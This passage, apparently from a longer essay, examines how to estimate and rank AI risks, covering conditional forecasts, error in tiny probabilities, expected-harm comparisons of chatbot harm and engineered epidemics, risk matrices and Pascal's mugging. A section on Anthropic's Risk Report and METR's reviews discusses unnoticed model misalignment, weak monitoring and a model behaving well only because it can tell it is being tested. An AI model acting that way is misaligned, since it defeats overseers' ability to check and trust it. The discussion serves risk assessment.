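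For cybercrime, a more ordinary harm, the panel's experts expected Americans to report $46 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so the forecast starts from a known figure, and anyone will be able to check it. The experts also saw about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected roughly the same number of authoritarian states as today.

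The gap between two conditional forecasts may reflect more than the effect of the condition. A world in which AI matches the best virologists probably differs in other ways too. It may have cheaper laboratory equipment, which makes attacks easier, and better vaccines, which make them less deadly. The forecasters may have included these differences, and if so, nobody can tell how much they contributed to the gap. Only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

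AI may make forecasting cheaper without solving this problem. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. An analyst could soon have thousands of conditional forecasts about AI threats without knowing how accurate they are.

### When the calculation may be wrong

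Some experts give very small probabilities for a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why such numbers need special treatment. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Even a careful argument is much more likely than that to contain a mistake. If *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound and *¬A* means that it isn't, the full probability is:

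**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)**

The vertical bar means "if". In Ord and colleagues' example, *P(X | A)* is one in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-1,000 chance if it is wrong. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The first half is about a thousandth of that, so the total probability is about a thousand times what the report gives.

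A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the earth. One analysis put the chance that a collider in New York State would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it relied partly on the earth having survived so far. Any survivor would observe that, as with the 300,000 years of human history. Two researchers noticed the flaw only after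 the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so finding the flaw did not mean that the danger was real.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example from the Large Hadron Collider. In a talk at Oxford, one of the physicists who had assessed the collider's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument, including one based on physics, is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

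A flawed argument can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be much higher and only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel. Doubt about their method still leaves the estimate well above one in a billion. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to revise it to one in a million, the result is about one in 10 million.

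The formula's main weakness is *P(X | ¬A)*, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what this chance is for a collider. The formula is therefore much better for showing that a tiny estimate can't be trusted than for producing a better one. It also makes little difference to larger estimates such as Carlsmith's 5%, where a flaw in the argument could easily raise or lower the result.

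For AI, the chance that an estimate rests on a mistake matters mainly when the estimate is a confident claim of safety. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model will help cause a pandemic at one in 10 million a year. If there is a 1% chance that its tests missed something important, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic in that case, the total is eleven times the company's number. A more precise calculation won't help, but an independent argument will. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three arguments. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they also couldn't lose their electric charge, so they would behave like ones that cosmic rays would already have produced harmlessly. The third was that, even if this was wrong, any black holes able to consume the earth quickly would have destroyed old stars long ago. All three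 arguments would have to fail before there was any danger.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider loss of control a speculative risk, think governments should not base policy on such probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their essay in AI as Normal Technology, describes the practice as laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". An insurer can justify a probability with past accidents, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion. Forecasters of human extinction through AI have no suitable record or tested theory, so they must rely on their own judgement. Nobody can measure how accurate that judgement is for rare or unique events, even if the same people predict elections well.

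The epidemic study shows how serious the measurement problem is. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower number, and by then the AI in question would be long out of date.

The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often work with imprecise and contested expert estimates, and when doing nothing is one of the options, they have no alternative.

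Aryeh Englander replied differently in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil. Englander argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions on AI, it is also too uncertain for anyone to say confidently that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. Englander agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates.

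Such policies are a good place to start, but they don't remove the need for a ranking, because two policies can both help across the whole range and still compete for the same budget. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat 3% and 5% as different findings, or adopt a rule that takes effect when some survey passes 1%. Their argument is much weaker against checking whether a decision would change from one end of a range, such as 0.4% to 12%, to the other.

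In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but argues that analysts don't have to ask for it as a probability, and recommends other tools for expressing uncertainty. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe or the end of the world. A survey's median gives equal weight to someone who answers "5%" after years of study and someone who picks it because it sounds reasonable. A method that records how much evidence lies behind each answer could distinguish them.

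### Forecasts that have already come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but forecasters have also made many near-term predictions about AI. Todd checked 18 months of these in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much.

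Some forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd also made an above-average forecast of 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July.

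This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because if the best forecasters can't predict a test score 18 months ahead, there is little reason to trust their precise probabilities for 2100. But the errors were mostly in the same direction, which makes them more useful than random noise. They also weaken the case for citing superforecasters as a reason not to worry, because the superforecasters, who in 2022 gave the lowest probability of extinction, were among the groups that most underestimated AI's progress.

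That doesn't mean the people who predicted catastrophe were right. Todd's scores mainly measure what AI can do, which is only the first of Carlsmith's six steps. Raising that step alone from 65% to 100% increases the product from 5% to 8%. Faster progress could also make the other steps more likely by leaving less time to prepare, but test scores don't show by how much. Similarly, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would increase the panel's risk estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%, but the 10% risk it assigns to a rapid future would still be untested.

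Forecasts about AI's effects on the world, which would include a catastrophe, were more accurate than forecasts about its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. So far, it would have been wrong to infer large economic effects from high test scores, though the gap between ability and effect may close.

The predictions also aren't independent. Mathematics, programming and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves in general, so someone who got that right would have done well on most of them. A dozen such successes are therefore closer to one or two independent ones as evidence. Todd makes the same point about the early forecasts in his own record, which were often halfway between a slower old trend and a faster new one.

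Smaller harms would provide a better test of forecasts about harm. The panel put even odds on a major AI harm event happening by 2035, if one happens by 2050. For the median expert, that comes to a 31% chance of one by 2035. This forecast will resolve within nine years, and the yearly cybercrime figures will come sooner. Checking forecasts against these outcomes would test whether forecasters can predict the damage an AI system does from its abilities, though success would not validate a forecast of extinction.

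### Judging a risk without a number

AI companies often avoid numerical probabilities when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims in words. It states that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. This claim rests on four arguments, including experience with earlier models and test results, each of which supports "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The report separately states that if such a misalignment existed, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

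Words like these avoid false precision, but readers can't reliably combine them. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of an unnoticed misalignment that Anthropic couldn't contain is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If they mean 0.5% and 80%, it is 0.5% × 20%, or 0.1%. Both readings are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of twenty, and neither result accounts for whether such a model would try to do something catastrophic. The combined strength of the four arguments also depends on how independent they are. If a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested, several of them could fail at once.

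The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

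The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change any conclusions. The result contains no frequency to use in the formula for expected harm, but it does include the reason for the judgement, which a bare "1%" would leave out. An assessment that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with every more capable model, whereas one that depended on strong safeguards might not.

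In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR had much more access to private data this time. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

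## Comparing a common small harm with a rare vast one

An analyst needs a common unit to compare a chatbot that slightly harms many users with an epidemic that may never happen. Public health researchers often use the healthy life-year, which is one year of life in full health. Someone who dies with 40 healthy years ahead of them loses 40 healthy life-years. Someone whose health is 5% worse for a year loses 0.05, or about 18 days.

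Suppose that one billion people use chatbots, and that in a year 1 in 1,000 of them suffers serious harm that would not have happened otherwise, at an average cost of 0.05 life-years. The first number is realistic, but the other two are invented. The expected harm is:

**1,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50,000 life-years a year**

For the epidemic, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that certain AI abilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. With exactly 100,000 deaths, and an invented loss of 40 life-years per death, the expected harm is:

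**0.012 × 100,000 × 40 = 48,000 life-years a year**

The near-tie comes from the invented numbers and is not a finding about AI. It makes a good starting point because a small change in those numbers would reverse the order.

### Break-even probabilities

An analyst who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still work out how probable it would have to be to match the common harm:

**break-even probability = life-years lost to the common harm ÷ (deaths × life-years per death)**

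For an event that kills one million people, this is 50,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × 40), or 0.125% a year.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Yearly probability at which it equals 50,000 life-years |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 |
| 1 million | 0.125%, or 1 in 800 |
| 10 million | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.000016%, or about 1 in 6 million |

Judging whether a risk is above or below its break-even probability is often easier than estimating the risk itself. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 300 times the break-even probability. To match that risk, the chatbot harm would have to reach 15 million life-years a year, or more than five days per user. The break-even probability in the last row would be even lower if it included the value of future generations, but probability forecasts are also least trustworthy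 for that row.

### Changing each input tenfold

The next table shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed. For each change, it gives the affected threat's new total in life-years and the threat that then ranks first.

| Input | Starting value | One tenth | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 1 billion | 5,000: epidemic first | Impossible |
| Share of users harmed | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000: epidemic first | 500,000: chatbots first |
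| Loss per user harmed | 0.05 life-years | 5,000: epidemic first | 500,000: chatbots first |
| Added yearly probability of an epidemic | 1.2 points | 4,800: chatbots first | 480,000: epidemic first |
| Deaths in the epidemic | 100,000 | Outside the forecast | 480,000: epidemic first |
| Loss per death | 40 life-years | 4,800: chatbots first | Impossible |

Nine of the twelve changes are possible, and five of those move the epidemic to first place. The number of users is fairly well known. The loss per death could be ten times too high only if the disease killed mostly very old people. The other four inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so research on them would improve the ranking much more than a better count of users.

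The number of deaths is the input most clearly set too low, because 100,000 is the smallest epidemic that the forecast covers. GovAI's model of attacks by lone terrorists uses an average of about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. With that number, the expected loss from the epidemic is 1.2 million life-years a year, 24 times the loss from chatbots. Even if the experts overestimated the added probability tenfold, the epidemic would still rank first, with 120,000 life-years lost a year. Chatbots would have to seriously harm about 1 user in 42 to match the full 1.2 million.

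### Why a single number misleads

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because several inputs can be wrong at once. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the true share of users harmed lies between a tenth of the starting value and ten times that value, and equally sure about the loss per user. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the chatbot total runs from about 1,900 to 1.3 million life-years, a factor of 26 in each direction. The factor would reach 100 only if both errors were large and went the same way.

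GovAI found that uncertainty widened from one estimate to the next when 11 experts and superforecasters reviewed its model. The top of the typical reviewer's 90% range was about 10 times the bottom for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 times for the yearly risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 times for the expected deaths.

Expected harm depends on the average of the range of possible outcomes, not the median. GovAI's median estimate is 14,000 deaths a year with help from AI, and its 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If the range is roughly log-normal, meaning a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is close to 60,000, four times the median. Because GovAI's main results are medians, they also seem to imply only 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, although the average in its model is 2.5 million.

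### Heavy tails

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000, but the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu account for nearly three quarters of the deaths, while the 36 smallest epidemics account for less than 1%.

Deaths from infectious diseases follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a single event can account for much of the total. By contrast, no single crash noticeably changes a country's yearly road deaths, so last year's number is a good guide to next year's. Cirillo and Taleb therefore consider it a common and serious error to compare deaths from infectious diseases with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders.

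The average of a heavy-tailed record is usually lower than the true average, because the worst possible event has probably not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve with a tail so heavy that the average would be infinite if the number of potential victims were unlimited. When they capped deaths at the world's population, the average was 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the record. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) advises forecasters against predicting the average, because it can be so extreme that people almost never observe it.

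Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits the same data equally well. Simulated log-normal epidemics looked just like the real ones, and Cirillo and Taleb's type of curve fit only the 21 largest. Corral is right that 72 rough historical estimates can't determine the shape of the curve, but the dispute matters less for a ranking than it seems to. The average of Corral's own curve is about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Without those impossible cases, the average is still roughly 11 million, more than twice the average in the record.

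Engineered epidemics may not follow the historical pattern. An attacker might pick the virus that is easiest to make, which may not be the deadliest. Forecasters whose answers GovAI examined thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than history suggests. Excluding epidemics that large lowers the average death toll per epidemic implied by most of GovAI's sources from 1 to 4.5 million to only 0.4 to 1.1 million.

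Harm from chatbots has a thinner tail, since it consists of many separate losses and the number of users limits the total. But the losses aren't fully independent, because one bad update to a popular model can affect hundreds of millions of people in the same week. A few years with little harm therefore don't guarantee another.

### Frequency curves

A frequency curve shows the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the F/N diagram, the version that regulators of other dangerous industries use to plot frequency (F) against number of deaths (N).

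In an invented example, 90% of the epidemics in the forecast kill 100,000 people, 9% kill 1 million and 1% kill 100 million. The added risk of 1.2 percentage points then gives this curve:

| Deaths | Added yearly probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1 million | 0.12%, or 1 in 830 |
| 100 million | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,300 |

The average is about 14,000 deaths a year, and the last row accounts for 85% of them. An analyst can calculate the average from the area under the whole curve, but can't reconstruct the curve from the average.

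*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, graphs two hypothetical diseases over about seven years. One comes back regularly and the other causes a single spike that lasts about a year, but their average yearly deaths are similar. A health service can plan for the regular disease by looking at past years. To prepare for the other, it needs vaccines and spare beds that will sit unused most of the time.

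Madhav and colleagues also estimated real curves for natural diseases by simulating many possible epidemics. In their simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, and one as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any year. The Center for Global Development provides another point on the curve, a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with about 10 million deaths, which is equivalent to a 35% chance over ten years. A government can use estimates like these to work out how often its emergency stocks would run out, which it couldn't do from the average of 2.5 million deaths alone.

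Some regulators consider the size of accidents as well as the risk to each person. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator on major industrial accidents, quotes a principle that judgements about safety measures should reflect the risk of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A rule that covered only individual risk could miss that danger. In the starting example, the epidemic causes 1,200 expected deaths a year, so the average person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 7 million. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk to a member of the public as "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million per plant. The epidemic would meet that standard, although it could kill 100,000 people or far more.

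### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix. This grid has likelihood categories on one axis and severity categories on the other, and each box has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also rate the smaller of two risks as the larger.

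This happens most easily when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, as they tend to be with AI. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that is high on one scale and low on the other gets a "medium" rating, and one that is low on both gets a "low" rating. Now take a set of hazards for which frequency is always 0.75 minus severity:

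- Hazard A has a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10. The matrix rates it medium, and its risk is 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.065.
- Hazard B has a frequency and a severity of 0.375. The matrix rates it low, but its risk is 0.141, more than twice as large.

Every medium-rated hazard in this set has less risk than every low-rated one. Choosing priorities by tossing a coin would work better than using the ratings, which is why Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless".

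In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) checked how much this matters in practice. They used Canadian data to place 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood in a matrix. The more frequent infections did tend to be milder, but the matrix still put them in the right order. An error appeared only after the researchers added four artificial infections that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

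That result is reassuring for blood banks, but AI threats vary much more than blood infections do. Even among the infections, the risks in the low category differed by a factor of about 1,000. A matrix whose top category is "more than 1 million deaths" puts a 1-in-2,000 chance of just over one million deaths in the same box as a 1-in-2,000 chance of eight billion, although the second risk is about 8,000 times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the categories with actual quantities and probability distributions. That seems right for a list of threats that runs from phone scams to extinction.

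For diffuse harms, it is also unclear whether severity means the loss to each victim or the total loss. The criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service put injuries that need little or no treatment in the lowest category and "impacts on a large number of patients" in the highest. A chatbot that slightly harmed a million people would fit both categories.

### Many people at small risk

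The classic reason to take small risks seriously is that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk, as the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). In his data on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore about half of the babies with the condition. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but only 13% of the cases.

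Harm from chatbots could follow the same pattern. Suppose that 1 million especially vulnerable users each have a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm, and that the other 999 million each have a 1 in 20,000 chance. The vulnerable users would account for 10,000 cases and everyone else for about 50,000. A safeguard that protected only the vulnerable users would miss about five cases out of six.

Rose also explained why a very common cause is hard to detect. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a comparison of people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility, and the disease would look genetic. As chatbot use becomes nearly universal, it will get harder to find non-users for comparison.

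None of this shows that a common small harm outranks a rare vast one. Rose was counting cases of the same disease, whereas getting bad advice and dying in an epidemic are very different losses. The epidemic also puts many people at small risk, since it threatens nearly everyone on earth, but its victims would all die at around the same time.

When a measure protects everyone, each person gains so little that a minor side effect can cancel the benefit. In a trial Rose mentions, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though only about 1 patient in 1,000 had a fatal complication each year.

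### What life-years leave out

Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, they can set the same limit for both and spend their safety budgets consistently. If the units differ, companies may tolerate much more risk in one area than in the other without noticing.

Money can serve as this unit. GovAI values a life at $8.75 million, a figure from the US disaster agency. At 40 life-years per death, that is about $219,000 per life-year. The chatbot harm in the starting example would equal about $11 billion a year, and the $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-related fraud would be about 4,100 life-years. But this conversion treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, even though losing $800 can make one victim miss a rent payment and hardly matter to another.

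A comparison is also unfair if it counts illness and distress for one threat and only deaths for the other. The starting example does this, since the epidemic's total leaves out people who get sick and survive. Madhav and colleagues count only deaths because they are easiest to measure, and they acknowledge that epidemics also damage economies, schooling and mental health.

Researchers can sometimes measure the harm from a false belief in deaths. For example, they can trace a false belief about a vaccine to missed vaccinations, and then to deaths. A false belief about a politician may affect no one's health, but the person who holds it has still been deceived.

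The harm from a manipulated election is harder to measure. An analyst could measure it by the policies that follow, such as a change in health spending, but then the manipulation would count as a benefit if the manipulator's candidate governed better than the rival would have. People who think voters have a right to choose their government without being tricked will reject that result, with good reason.

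Lost autonomy is similarly hard to measure. Health researchers can ask patients how many years of life they would give up to be cured, but someone who has handed their decisions to a chatbot may not feel that anything is missing. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds rely mostly on the principle of utility, which focuses on outcomes and general welfare, while other criteria for acceptable risk may rest on fairness or rights.

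It is therefore better to record these harms in separate columns, each in its own units, than to invent an exchange rate. An analyst can still calculate what exchange rate would change the ranking. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million people a false belief about an election. For this to be as bad as losing 50,000 life-years, each false belief would have to be as bad as losing about two days of healthy life. Anyone who thinks it is worse than that should rank the deception higher. If one threat is worse than another in every column, an analyst can rank them without an exchange rate.

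### Can small losses add up to a death?

In the starting example, a million people each lose about 18 days, which adds up to the 50,000 life-years. The calculation counts this loss as equal to 1,250 deaths. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which lists a limitation of risk matrices: no number of low risks can add up to a medium one. A formula for expected harm has the opposite problem, because it adds up every harm, however small.

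The best argument for adding up harms across people starts with how one person would weigh them. Losing 18 days of life for certain is the same average loss as a 1 in 800 chance of losing 40 years. Suppose a million people each consider the two equally bad. If all of them took the gamble, about 1,250 would die. A ranking that treats the million small losses and the 1,250 deaths as equal therefore matches each person's own judgment.

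The argument becomes much less convincing when the losses are tiny. If a new safety warning took a billion users one minute a week, they would together lose about 99,000 years each year. If we simply add up the time, that is as bad as killing almost 2,500 people, which hardly anyone would accept. Part of the mistake is treating a minute of waiting as a minute of lost life. But even if waiting were only 1% as bad as losing life, the warning would still count as about 25 deaths.

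Many people would draw a line between these cases. They would say that eighteen days of poor health is serious enough to weigh against a death if enough people suffer it, but a minute's delay is not. The line is hard to place because any limit treats two almost identical losses very differently. An analyst can at least calculate the totals twice, once with every loss and once without those below a stated size, such as one day. If the ranking changes, it depends on an ethical choice that more data won't settle.

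Calculating the second total for chatbots requires knowing how the harm is spread among users. An average loss of 0.05 life-years across a million people could mean that each had a bad few weeks, or that 1 in 800 died and the rest recovered completely. In the latter case, there would be 1,250 deaths and no small losses.

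## Whether vast stakes and tiny probabilities should decide the ranking

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The death tolls differ by about 1%, but Parfit thought the second war was many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* describes how some of Parfit's followers concluded that preventing human extinction is overwhelmingly important.

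Simple arithmetic seems to support letting vast stakes decide the ranking, even when the probabilities are tiny. If 10 billion people live in every century of the next billion years, extinction now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. At 50 healthy years per life, extinction would need a yearly probability of only 1 in 100 trillion to match the invented chatbot harm of 50,000 life-years. If only people alive today count, it would need a probability of 1 in 6 million. Counting future lives would therefore make fraud, slanted chatbots and even an epidemic with millions of deaths matter mainly for how they changed the odds of extinction.

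Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. But mild doubt about the premise makes little difference, because even an analyst who gives it a 1% chance of being right, and weights future lives accordingly, still counts 10¹⁵ of them.

### Pascal's mugging

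The best-known objection to this kind of arithmetic is Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger asks for $5 and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the victim refuses. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with 7.6 trillion levels, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the expected number of deaths is below one only if the probability that the threat is real is below 1 in 3^^^^3, and nobody can reasonably be that sure of anything. Formal versions of Occam's razor don't help much, because they assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that take more information to describe, and 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

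The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is a good reason to believe in God. A common reply is that some other god might reward unbelievers, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky points out that finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, even a tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3, outweighs everything else. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would have no common sense to stop it, and he had no satisfactory solution.

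*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows that the numbers needn't be so extreme. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his promise. He hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average in exchange for one.

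Pascal gives a better answer earlier in the conversation, when the mugger offers to pay back 2,000 times the money. He replies that such a large promise is less believable than a small one. This answer works as long as the probability of repayment falls at least as fast as the promise grows. It fails once Pascal accepts a fixed probability that the mugger can deliver any amount.

Anyone who wants a particular threat at the top of a ranking can put it there by imagining more victims, as the mugger does. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses an argument about saving 10⁵⁴ future people. A threat to that many people would outrank the certain loss of 10¹⁷ lives if its probability were above 1 in 10³⁷. No evidence about AI could distinguish a probability of 1 in 10³⁷ from one of 1 in 10⁴⁰.

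### The case for paying the mugger

Some philosophers think the reasoning is less absurd than it looks. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), defends the view that any chance above zero, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than the certainty of a modest one. Suppose a donor could spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for sure or on research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. On this view, the research is the better choice.

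Wilkinson admits this is counterintuitive, but gives evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in 1 million chance.

The main argument for fanaticism is that every alternative has implications that are very hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems like a good deal, and so does the next swap, for a ticket worth 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower. After 50,000 such trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

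Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such gambles must accept one of three uncomfortable conclusions:

- It can be reckless, and give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a big enough one.
- It can be timid, and at some point refuse even an enormous increase in the payoff because the probability would fall slightly.
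- It can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Giving up the last principle makes a ranking impossible, so anyone ranking threats has to choose between recklessness and timidity. The most natural form of timidity is a limit on how much any outcome can matter. For example, an analyst could decide that no catastrophe counts as worse than losing 800 billion lives, 100 times the present population. At 50 healthy years per life, a threat would then need a yearly probability of at least 1 in 800 million to match the chatbot harm, however many victims it might have.

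This stops the mugger, but the analyst has no way to measure where the limit should be. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, since another year of suffering seems no less bad when many others have come before it.

Wilkinson also objects that if the total value of all lives has an upper limit, whether a safe policy is better than a risky one could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, although neither policy can affect them. This is because, under such a limit, each new good life adds less value the more good lives there have already been.

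In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, Schwitzgebel (2024) draws a different lesson from the devil's tickets. He argues that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people can sometimes stop using it without being irrational. That is a sensible way to deal with a mugger, but people who publish a ranking also have to say when they stopped calculating and why. Otherwise, they can drop any result they dislike.

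### Ignoring very small probabilities

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton called this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 (Wikipedia, *Nicolausian discounting*). The usual defence of maximizing expected value is that it gives the best results over many gambles. Monton objects that people live only once, and one lifetime is too short to expect to win a gamble with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance.

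Wilkinson accepts that this may be a good reason for someone planning their own life but rejects it for moral decisions, because countless people make those and the luck averages out across them. That reply seems weaker for human extinction, because many people's efforts to prevent it bear on the same event, which either happens or doesn't.

A cut-off also means that a risk just above it counts in full while a risk just below it counts for nothing. One argument for a cut-off is that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule has to tolerate small errors, and people may therefore treat a probability close to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the cut-off would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore any probability below some small ε, they may also ignore any below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities.

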